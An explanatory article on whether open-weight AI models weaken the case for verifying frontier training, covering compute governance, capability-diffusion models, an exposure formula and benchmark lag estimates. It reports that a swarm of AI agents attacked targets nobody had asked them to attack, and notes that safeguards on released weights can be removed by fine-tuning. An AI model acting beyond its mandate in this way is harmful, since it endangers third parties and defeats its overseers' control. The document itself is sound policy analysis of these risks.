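# Open-weight AI models and the value of verifying who trains AI

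## The claim, and the terms it rests on

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The best open-weight models are now only months behind the strongest models that companies keep private. Researchers have been working out how states might agree to limit the training of powerful AI and verify that the limits are being followed. Several writers have suggested that open-weight models make such verification less valuable, because knowing who trained a model with dangerous abilities may not be worth much if anyone will soon be able to download it for free.

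### Training, running and releasing a model

A large language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. Training sets these numbers. The developer starts with random weights, has the model predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of documents, and after each batch adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. After that, the weights stay fixed. Running the model, called inference, means using those weights to compute a response to a user's text.

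Training takes far more hardware than running a single copy. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips on which AI runs. A cluster of only a few GPUs can then run the model. (The frontier is the most capable models in existence at a given time; the public frontier includes only those their developers have released.) A company with millions of customers needs many chips because it runs many copies, but someone who wants the model for one purpose does not. The weights are also easy to move, since those of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

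With a closed model, outsiders send text to the developer's computers and get an answer back. Because the developer keeps the weights, it can watch for misuse, filter answers, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. These measures, together with the refusals the model learns in training, are its safeguards. With an open-weight model, the user holds the weights and can run the model without the developer. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code. The difference matters to people who want to study or reproduce a model, but much less to those who only want to use it. Some open-weight licences forbid certain uses, though Lambert adds that much of this has never been tested in court.

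Two techniques let a developer gain abilities without paying for a full training run. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, giving it some of the stronger model's abilities. The developer needs only those outputs, which a paying customer of a closed model can collect. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further to change what it does. It typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

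### Why proposals for verification start from training

Verifying development means checking who trains AI models, at what scale and under what rules, so that the parties to an agreement can see whether it is being kept. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a rule that states might want to check, which is that every future frontier model must be tested before wide deployment for how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. As in arms control, a state that holds back while its rival does not may end up weaker, so it will hold back only if it can see that the rival is doing the same.

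Most proposals look for that evidence in computing power, or "compute". The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief for policymakers, lists five properties that make compute useful for verification. Frontier training requires it, and the amount required has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Large clusters are conspicuous. Unlike data and algorithms, chips can be withheld from another party. Inspectors can count chips and measure what they do. And one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Baker and colleagues therefore limit their proposals to uses of thousands of chips over several months, so they would not affect smaller users.

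Existing law also focuses on training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports for training above 10^26. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) calls this approach "a governance of training" and points out that none of these rules imposes any duty for running a model.

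An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Chips are a similar bottleneck for training AI models, but a trained model is a file, with no comparable physical constraint.

### The claim, step by step

Set out so that one can test its parts separately, the claim runs as follows.

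1. A dangerous capability appears first at the frontier. The relevant evidence is direct testing of models on hacking and biology, with dates attached. A small specialised model that got there first would count against this premise.

2. Within months an open-weight model matches it. The time between the first closed model to reach a capability level and the first open-weight model to reach it is the lag. Benchmark comparisons measure it for general ability. Direct tests matter more for dangerous skills, where the UK's AI Security Institute, as Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, reports, put the lag in hacking at four to seven months.

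3. Nobody can recall published weights, and whoever holds them can remove the safeguards. The first half hardly needs an experiment, since it is true of any file that thousands of people have copied. The second half does: researchers fine-tune released models and measure what the models will then do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds no method that gives reliable assurance against such tampering, although keeping harmful material out of the training data makes some harmful skills harder to restore.

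4. Running a model is cheaper and less visible than training one. Estimates of hardware and cost bear on this, and the answer depends on the size of the model. The largest open models still take substantial compute and skill to serve, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore places the risk from them mainly with well-resourced actors.

5. So knowing who trains does not tell you who holds the capability. This follows from the other four, and no separate measurement will establish it. Field reports of distillation and misuse can show whether the gap between trainers and holders has mattered in practice.

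The conclusion is only that a register of training runs is a poor guide to who can do what with AI. It does not settle whether verification loses its value, which depends on what verification was supposed to achieve.

### What verification is for

The claim most weakens the case for verification when the threat is a small group that wants to break into hospital networks or build a pathogen. Such a group will download a frontier model rather than train one, so even a perfect system of inspections could run for years without recording the group's name. Verification of training still has some use, because an agreement that stops everyone from training a model with a given capability also prevents an open-weight version. For a capability that frontier models already have, though, what remains is time for defenders to prepare before it is available without safeguards, and the lag between frontier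 and open-weight models determines how long they have. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* proposes building policy around these periods, which it calls "adaptation buffers", instead of trying to keep the technology from spreading.

Reassuring rival states is a separate purpose of verification. A government fears that a rival will gain a secret lead, and weights that anyone can download don't give the rival anything the government can't also have. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that openness is irrelevant to this danger. However, the claim still applies indirectly. Ansari reports four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for reaching frontier capability while staying below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the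 model runs. Fine-tuning and reuse both start from something somebody else has trained, and open-weight models are the easiest to get. A state could use them to come close to a forbidden level of capability with training runs too small for inspectors to notice.

The remaining aim is to prevent loss of control over systems more capable than today's. Copying existing models does not create such a system, so the spread of open weights does not undermine most of the case for verification. Barnett goes further and argues that if someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, restraining it will require monitoring every cluster able to run it, including very small ones. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because ordinary training scatters copies of the weights across many chips and saves many intermediate versions, and a state that had destroyed them all could not prove it to a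 rival. Barnett concludes that governments should stop the training instead. On this view, the fact that weights cannot be recalled is a reason to start verifying development soon.

One exception, which Barnett also discusses, is a model that can automate AI research. It could help its holders find more efficient training methods, and so bring dangerous training runs within reach of clusters that nobody monitors. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) thinks current open-weight models are well short of this because they are not intelligent enough, they cannot work for long enough at a stretch, and the research takes more compute than developers behind the frontier have. danielms discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models. The argument about compute seems stronger than the one about intelligence, which could stop being true within the next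 few releases.

Two replies to the claim are based on these distinctions. The first is frontier-only verification, which would cover only the training of models more capable than any yet released, on the grounds that these models introduce new dangers. The second is release norms, which are shared rules or expectations about when a developer may publish a model's weights and after what tests. These norms would affect how fast capabilities spread.

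### Where the argument comes from

No single text sets out all five steps and draws the conclusion about verifying an international agreement. The parts have circulated since at least 2023, and the earliest versions are concessions by people who favoured controlling compute. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international body with a cap on training compute, allowed that a compute threshold may become unviable as advanced models get smaller and cheaper to build. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the standard case for governing compute, warned that risky capabilities will become increasingly achievable on "ungovernable" hardware. Both concessions are about efficiency letting more people train models and do not depend on open weights, whereas the claim concerns people who never train a model.

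By mid-2024 the concession had become an argument in its own right. In May, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argued that controlling which systems developers build, and how these spread, gets less feasible as developers multiply, and urged more work on adapting to the results. Two months later, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024), a Cambridge dissertation, gave the fullest early statement of the argument. It described a "Big Compute" paradigm in which powerful models are few, expensive and trained on large clusters that regulators can track. Kembery contrasted this with five trends that together stop regulators from tracking models: small models, hidden models, models augmented after training, decentralised computing and open weights. Kembery was cautious about when this would happen, and allowed that progress in shrinking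 models might stall.

Some writers have made a parallel argument about export controls on chips. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) argued that such controls cannot keep up with a technology that is easy to copy, and a 2026 article in Just Security made a similar point about Chinese open-weight models. Ansari's September 2026 survey reports a stronger version from Alexander, who holds that capable open-weight models make governance through compute chokepoints partly obsolete. Barnett comes closest to making the whole claim, in a paper from August 2026, but argues for the opposite policy.

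### The 2026 debate about pacing the frontier

The question became more pressing in the summer of 2026, when the leading companies began discussing a slowdown in public. On July 28, a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared with 1,134 signatures from employees of those companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown, a distinction thezvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. According to the letter, each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone, which is the obstacle that verification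 is supposed to remove. The Next Web observed that the same companies had been championing openness only days earlier.

In September Amodei went from preparing for a slowdown to calling for one. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI was speeding up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek coordination with authoritarian states, to the extent that they can verify compliance. A second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems may improve their successors. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh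 on public model release*, describes one of these limits as a waiting period of perhaps 60 days before a developer may use a new model to train the next. Amodei still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

Open-weight models had only a small part in the month's argument about AI safety. Hedlin, writing on the day President Xi arrived at the White House for a summit, complained that they had received surprisingly little attention. This may be partly because the calls for pacing are mostly about loss of control, where the claim has the least force. But pacing also affects the lag between frontier and open-weight models. If frontier developers slow down and the developers behind them do not, open-weight models catch up and defenders lose preparation time. If the developers behind owe most of their progress to distilling frontier models, they will slow down too, and the lag may hardly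 change.

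## Models of how AI capability spreads

Whether progress in open-weight models would slow along with the frontier depends on how capability spreads from the leading developers to everyone else. The simplest account includes only the cost of training and leaves out downloads.

### Falling costs and who gets there first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) considers a developer who spends i dollars on training a model. Hardware prices determine how many operations the money buys, b = h(i), and the available algorithms determine how well the resulting model performs, p = f(b). Performance as a function of spending is therefore p = f(h(i)), which the paper calls compute efficiency. It rises over time because chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost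 over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Rising efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given amount of spending achieves higher performance. The two happen together, because an improvement that lets a small company train last year's best model also lets the largest company train a better one.

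Pilz and colleagues illustrate how AI capability spreads with three actors: a large investor in compute, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with "Capability X", an unspecified capability that appears once a model passes some level of performance. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to train one first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual can do so, the large investor has models far beyond Capability X.

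The few developers that spend the most should usually reach dangerous capabilities first. That gives governments a short list of developers to watch, and a "critical period" before the capabilities reach malicious or careless actors. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest investors addresses the most severe risks for a time. They don't expect this to last, because if the leaders stop at some dangerous level, costs will keep falling and more developers will be able to build what the leaders decided not to.

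There are exceptions to the order of arrival. A specialised model may need little compute. Training AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the operations used to train GPT-3, a language model from the same year, and similar biological tools could matter for weapons. Performance can also reach a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which further improvement had little value and other developers could catch up. A ceiling on a dangerous skill would hurt defenders who were relying on a better model to protect them. However, leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep their best algorithms secret, which widens their advantage.

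The most important assumption for open-weight models is that each actor can use only the models it trains. Pilz and colleagues drop this assumption late in the paper, when they discuss published weights. In their example, if the company with the moderate budget publishes its model, the individual gains Capability X the same day. When the individual gains the capability then depends mainly on when someone who can afford the training decides to publish, and little on training costs.

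### Adapting before a capability spreads

In 2025, Toner drew a policy conclusion from the same falling costs. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep misusable AI away from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards. Toner agrees with them that AI may soon make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a novel pathogen, and that some people would try, but she disagrees that anyone can keep the capability from spreading.

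Toner's argument depends on a distinction between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A government with a frontier target cares about whatever systems are strongest at a given time, so it can concentrate on a few enormous clusters. A government with a fixed-capability target wants to prevent something specific, such as a novice engineering smallpox in a garage. The compute needed for that falls every year, so the government has to watch more and more people and hardware. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Even though uranium is scarce, nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

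Toner would use the interval before a capability spreads, which she calls the "adaptation buffer", to prepare for it. The buffer starts when people can clearly see the capability coming and ends when it is widely available. Developers can lengthen it by keeping frontier models private for a while, which Toner favours. Researchers can make it start earlier with better forecasts, for example by running trials of how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon. In the meantime, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, invest in broader vaccines and help utilities rework their cybersecurity. Toner says she is no expert in biosecurity or cybersecurity and offers the list as a sketch.

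Toner acknowledges that the plan could fail. Several threats might arrive together, or the preparations might prove too hard to finish in time. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking, leaving little or no buffer. Timing is a problem even without such surprises. She had in mind a lag of months or years between frontier models and their open equivalents. A lag of only a few months might be long enough to build stockpiles, but it is too short to develop a universal flu vaccine.

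Toner objects to using tools such as chip controls to keep a fixed capability from terrorists, which is not an argument against verifying development. She excludes loss of control from her argument, and thinks that chip controls are much more realistic for frontier targets. She also suggests that features built into chips might help to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

### The "Big Compute" critique

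Kembery goes further than Toner and questions whether regulators can rely on compute at all. The "Big Compute" paradigm assumes that frontier models are few and that their training is easy to track. It also assumes that training compute predicts a model's capabilities, so that a compute threshold can trigger tests before release.

Each of Kembery's five trends removes some of this. Small models reach dangerous levels of capability below the compute threshold. Hidden models are missing from the register, perhaps because their developers ignore it or work in a country without one. Augmented models gain abilities after training, so the compute on record understates what they can do. Kembery cites an estimate by Davidson and colleagues that techniques such as better prompting can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20, for less than 1% of the cost. Decentralised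 computing spreads training across many sites. This was the weakest of the five trends in 2024, when one marketplace for it offered 85 high-end GPUs, while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400. With open weights, users don't have to train a model at all.

Some of these trends damage verification more than others. Training a small, hidden or decentralised model still involves a training run that inspectors can look for, so lower thresholds or better detection would help to some extent. But when someone downloads a model and improves it with clever prompting, there is no training run to find.

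Kembery adds two ideas for thinking about the lag. The first is the "slipstream effect", in which better frontier models make it cheaper to build the models behind them, for instance by generating their training data. This is close to what dependence means here, the share of a follower's progress that comes from frontier models. The second is to picture a "high water mark" instead of a frontier, because every model below the mark remains available and a new technique may make an old one dangerous. Kembery still expects compute to remain an important tool for governing the largest models, and Toner reaches roughly the same conclusion.

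### Two kinds of risk

These accounts suggest a simple model, original to this reference, that divides risk into two parts. Risk from released weights covers harm that people can do with models they can already download. Risk from better models covers harm that requires a more capable model than any released so far. Some of those better models already exist behind their developers' safeguards, and others nobody has trained yet.

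Verifying AI development directly addresses the risk from better models. It can't reduce the risk from weights already released, and it can slow the growth of risk from open-weight models only by delaying the training of models that someone would later have published.

Suppose defenders need D months to prepare for a capability, and start when a frontier model first shows it. An open-weight model follows L months later. The period in which people can misuse the capability without safeguards, before defences are ready, is then

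exposure = max(0, D − L).

If defence takes 12 months and a capability spreads four months after it appears at the frontier, exposure lasts eight months. Each extra month of lag removes a month of exposure, until exposure reaches zero at a lag of 12 months. Good forecasting also reduces exposure, because defenders can start earlier. If they start six months before the capability appears at the frontier, exposure falls from eight months to two.

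### What happens when the frontier slows

How pacing affects this exposure depends on what the followers do. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, and finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months. These averages imply that the frontier gains 2 points a month.

Now suppose the leading developers halve their speed to 12 points a year, and inspectors confirm it. If the follower is fully dependent and stays 8 points behind, its lag grows from four months to eight because the frontier takes twice as long to advance 8 points. Exposure falls from eight months to four. An independent follower still gains 24 points a year from its own research, so it closes the gap at 12 points a year and catches up after eight months. By then the lag is zero and defenders are exposed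 for the full 12 months. If the follower keeps advancing, its open-weight model becomes the new frontier.

A rate of 24 points a year may be too high. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, at which an 8-point gap is a lag of 6.9 months. If the frontier then slows to 7 points a year, the dependent follower's lag grows to 13.7 months, which is longer than defenders need, while the independent follower catches up after 13.7 months. These times are longer than in the faster example, but the slowdown still lengthens the dependent follower's lag and shortens the independent follower's.

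The weak point in this example is the assumption that a dependent follower stays 8 points behind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries with a different rule. The follower's speed is a + δG, where a is its own research, G is the gap, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by absorbing what the leader has worked out. A fully dependent follower has a = 0. To stay 8 points behind a frontier that gains 2 points a month, it must close a quarter of the gap each month. If the frontier slows to 1 point a month, the gap shrinks until a quarter of it equals 1 point, which leaves the follower 4 points behind. The slower frontier takes four months to cover 4 points, so the lag rises temporarily to about five months and then returns to its original four months.

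Gan's rule seems to describe distillation better. Collecting a model's outputs and training on them probably takes about the same time whether the frontier is moving quickly or slowly, so the copier would stay a fixed time behind. A fixed distance in capability would make more sense if copies always fell short of the original by a similar margin. The table compares the assumptions, with defence taking 12 months in every case.

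| | Eventual lag, frontier at 24 points a year | Exposure | Eventual lag, frontier at 14 points a year | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 4 months | 8 months | 6.9 months | 5.1 months |
| Half speed, dependent follower stays 8 points behind | 8 months | 4 months | 13.7 months | none |
| Half speed, dependent follower stays a fixed time behind | 4 months | 8 months | 6.9 months | 5.1 months |
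| Half speed, independent follower | none, after 8 months | 12 months | none, after 13.7 months | 12 months |

Real followers presumably combine borrowing with their own research. Under Gan's rule, a follower eventually overtakes the frontier if its own research is faster than the slowed frontier. If the frontier halves its speed, any follower that was initially less than half dependent on borrowing will overtake it. In the example at 24 points a year, a follower that is one-quarter dependent draws level after about 11 months, while one that is 80% dependent settles three months behind, a month closer than before the slowdown. Under this rule, the slowdown never permanently lengthens the lag, however dependent the follower is.

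Pacing can still help despite this, because the date a capability arrives matters as well as the lag. Consider a dangerous capability 12 points above the present frontier. At 24 points a year, closed models reach it after six months and open-weight models after ten. If the frontier halves its speed and the follower is fully dependent, closed models take 12 months. Open-weight models take about 16 months if the follower stays a fixed time behind, or 20 if it stays 8 points behind. In either case, defenders who foresee the capability and start today will be ready. If the follower is independent, open-weight models still reach it after ten months, two months before the developers who slowed down.

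A slowdown at the frontier therefore also slows followers that depend on it, but lets independent followers take the lead. How a dependent follower borrows from the frontier affects the size of its lag, but not whether it slows down.

There is no good estimate of dependence to put into the model. Gan's figure of 81% for a follower six months behind depends on the assumption that such a follower would need 12 months to catch a leader who stopped altogether. In a simpler version of the calculation, an initial lead of four months gives 94%, and one of eight months gives 58%. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), a statistical analysis, gives some reason to doubt such high figures. It finds no evidence that stronger frontier models from rivals predict that a developer's new model will be stronger, after controlling for the quality of that developer's previous model.

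Governments might also try to reduce the borrowing itself. In Gan's simulations, the follower takes 12 months to catch a halted leader. Halving the rate of diffusion raises this to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it to only 13.3. Gan does not model the cost or feasibility of either measure.

### What these models leave out

The exposure formula assumes that defence is finished on a known date. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) instead treats the timing as uncertain. Giving selected defenders early access to a model helps only if they deploy their protection before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute, perhaps by theft, distillation or a foreign model. Suppose deployment takes a random time averaging one year, and adversaries find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average, as in Commey's baseline. The chance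 that a given defender deploys in time is then about 25% with a four-month head start and about 37% with eight months. These rates are only illustrative, but they suggest that a lag shorter than D still protects some people, and that a longer one still leaves some unprotected.

Keeping a model closed can delay defenders as well as attackers. In Commey's baseline, a defender without early access needs about 1.43 years to find a substitute, longer than a sophisticated adversary does. Small organisations in that position may be unable to use the months before an open-weight release to prepare, since they lack the tool they would prepare with. Release also helps opportunists who would never have found a substitute, and Commey does not conclude that it is better.

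D is also likely to change as models improve. AI can speed up defence, but *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of release decisions, argues that it speeds up attack more. A defender has to build and test a patch, while an attacker only has to write an exploit. Equal access to a better model therefore leaves defenders relatively worse off, so the paper argues for giving defenders access first.

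Using a single figure for L is also a simplification. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in hacking and four months behind in general capability. The risk from released weights depends on the lag in the skill an attacker needs and on whether the attacker can run the model.

The worked examples also assume that the follower's own research proceeds at a constant pace, but it is likely to speed up as chips accumulate. Gan calculates how this would affect an agreement in which both sides pause. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch the leader. It would need 8.6 months if it resumed after one year and 5.7 months if it resumed after two, even though the gap in capability had not changed.

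Finally, the calculations assume that the follower always publishes its weights. Better chips or more distillation can help a developer reach the frontier, but it may then choose to sell access instead of releasing its weights. In that case, the lag for open-weight models grows even though the follower has caught up.

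## Benchmark comparisons of open and closed models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method, so different models' results can be compared. Most estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, including the four-month figure in the examples above, are based on benchmark scores. Estimates for 2026 range from about two months to about ten, and much of the spread comes from differences in method.

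### How to compute a lag

The usual method starts on the day an open-weight model's weights become public. The researcher takes its score and looks back for the first closed model that scored at least as well:

lag = release date of the open model − release date of the first closed model with an equal or higher score.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lagged behind closed models at release. Moonshot released the weights on November 4, 2026, and the model scored 337 on the index Raschka used. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier.

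The best open-weight model's lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so the lag is smallest at release. On December 3, 29 days after its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models, but its lag had grown from 64 days to 93. If a new open-weight leader appeared every 90 days, always 64 days behind, the lag would climb to 154 days before each new release and average 109.

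The lag measured at an open-weight model's release also understates the lag for many capabilities that defenders might care about. The new model passes every level between the previous open-weight leader's score and its own at once, whereas closed models passed the lower levels before they reached the new model's score, so the lag at those levels is longer.

All these figures describe the past. Defenders would rather know when an open-weight model will match today's best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on Raschka's index. Nobody can measure that until it happens, and a past lag predicts it only if open and closed models each keep improving at their past pace.

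### How an index merges many benchmarks

According to Epoch AI, individual benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score so highly that the test no longer separates them. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks.

The stitching relies on models that have taken several of the same tests. GPT-5 mini, for example, scored 78% on a set of competition-style mathematics problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark. With enough overlaps of this kind, a statistical model can estimate the difficulty of every benchmark and the capability of every AI model together. In simplified form,

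expected score = σ(a(C − d)),

where C is the AI model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. This puts two models on one scale even if they never took the same test.

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a different measure, the Intelligence Index, and changes its tests from version to version. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gave that model, Moonshot's previous flagship, a score of 57. A later listing gives Kimi K3 44 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53. The drop in Kimi K3's score presumably comes from the change in tests, so scores from different versions cannot be compared. Raschka therefore used the company's Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over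 time.

The choice of index can change the measured lag between open and closed models by months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied one version of the Intelligence Index to models of all ages and found that DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, was 9.8 months behind. In Epoch AI's scores from October 2025, the first closed model to match DeepSeek V3 was OpenAI's o1-mini, released about three and a half months earlier. Epoch AI's scores are the better guide for older models, because the version yaroslavvb used relies on tests that are hard for today's models. Older models all get similarly low scores on those tests, so small errors can reorder them.

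### Results from the general indexes

Epoch AI has published two estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. The October 2025 estimate covers models since January 2023 and puts the average lag at 3.5 months (90% interval: 1.1 to 5.3 months), though the headline figure was three months. The average capability gap was 7 points (interval: 0 to 14). The gap varied widely over time. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until o1-mini appeared.

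The May 2026 estimate uses a different procedure. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the closed frontier was not significantly better than that model. This produced the four-month lag used in the earlier examples. The accompanying gap is 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. Epoch AI refits its index many times on randomly resampled benchmark scores, and counts the open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the refits. At that point, the open-weight model is probably still a few points behind. Requiring its best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's raises the average lag to six months. The lenient rule probably explains much of the mismatch in the earlier examples, where an 8-point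 gap corresponded to four months by one calculation and 6.9 by another.

Six months therefore seems the better estimate of how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. If defenders need 12 months to prepare, they would be exposed for six months instead of eight.

Raschka's figures are more recent and show somewhat shorter lags, at least for Chinese models. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1, and 177 days behind two days later. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months ahead of Ergo, so the overall lag currently depends on what Chinese developers decide to publish.

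### Public and private tests

Developers can raise a model's score on a public benchmark without making the model much better at anything else. They may fail to remove the test questions from the training data, or they may train the model on close imitations of the tasks. Private benchmarks, whose questions the testers keep secret, make this harder.

A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public, suggests that open-weight models trail closed models by 8–10 months on private benchmarks and 4–6 months on public ones. These estimates come from about 110 measurements of the time between the first closed model crossing a score threshold and the first open-weight model crossing the same threshold. The thresholds on each benchmark are usually five percentage points apart.

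Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models do relatively worse on private tests and suggests that their developers tune more aggressively to public ones. It warns that its estimate may therefore be too low.

Some of the difference may have other causes. To protect their questions, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve a model badly enough to lower its score. Closed models may also have had an advantage on two of the private benchmarks, because OpenAI had access to FrontierMath and the ARC-AGI puzzles were partly exposed when testers sent them to closed models. The researchers also had to judge which measurements to keep, since few benchmarks test every important model. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial selection, and the researchers overruled it in places. The estimate of 8–10 months may therefore be somewhat too high, though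 these problems would have to be serious to account for the whole difference.

A test by Epoch AI gives a result between the two ranges. Models look at 60 photos from three IKEA furniture builds and have to spot assembly mistakes (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open-weight models about seven months behind. Few developers are likely to have trained for this task, so it is a useful check on the more familiar benchmarks. But the test is small, and if each photo counts as one question, chance alone could move a score of 80% by about ten points either way, or roughly two months of progress at the recent rate.

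Kimi K3 shows that an open-weight model can also do well on private tests. On Artificial Analysis's fully private test of office work, it came second only to Claude Fable 5, with a rating of 1,543 against Fable's 1,574. If these ratings work as they do in chess, Kimi K3 would win about 46% of direct comparisons with Fable. Its results elsewhere varied widely. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 writes that some of them, taken at face value, put it level with closed models launched only 7 to 49 days earlier, but doubts that it had really caught up. Raschka's index puts it 95 days behind at release.

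### Frontier models that outsiders cannot test

Every estimate so far counts from the day a closed model becomes publicly available, but the developer has usually had the model for some time by then. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Assuming that Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, the paper calculates that 114 days passed before the company released Claude Fable 5. Amazon Ergo matched Fable 5 after another 175 days, which puts it about 289 days behind when counted from the assumed end of training.

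Open-weight developers also take time between training and release, so part of this delay may cancel out. Some closed models are never released. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and gives this as another reason the true gap may be larger than its estimate.

The end of training is the more relevant starting point for verifying development, because a government worried about a rival's secret lead needs to know what the rival has already trained. The extra months help defenders only if the developer tells them about the capability or gives them early access.

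### Whether the lag is shrinking

The trend differs by measure. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb finds that the lag fell from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in the first half of 2026. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a similar trend line until it reached zero on the date in the title, partly as a joke. When Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost flat, at just under 5 months. Raschka's measurement from the predicted day puts the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

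Cloutier and colleagues also find a shrinking lag, using a different method. They divide the history of language models into three eras, choose benchmarks for each, and measure how long open-weight models took to catch the era's first leading closed model. In the era of reasoning models, which began with o1-preview in September 2024, open-weight models took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), they took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to pass GPT-5.2. The researchers describe the time as halving with each era, but six months is about 70% of 8.5, and three eras are too few to establish a trend.

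Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models lag closed models by about 4.4 months. It uses data from METR, which measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The task length that open-weight models can manage doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, though small errors in either rate would change that estimate substantially.

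In the comparison of 17 benchmarks the lag has grown since January 2025, on private and public tests alike.

| Measure | Latest lag | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule (January–May 2026) | Roughly stable |
| Raschka, Progress Index | 93 days (December 2026) | No clear trend |
| yaroslavvb, Intelligence Index | 3.4 months (June 2026) | Shrinking since December 2024 |
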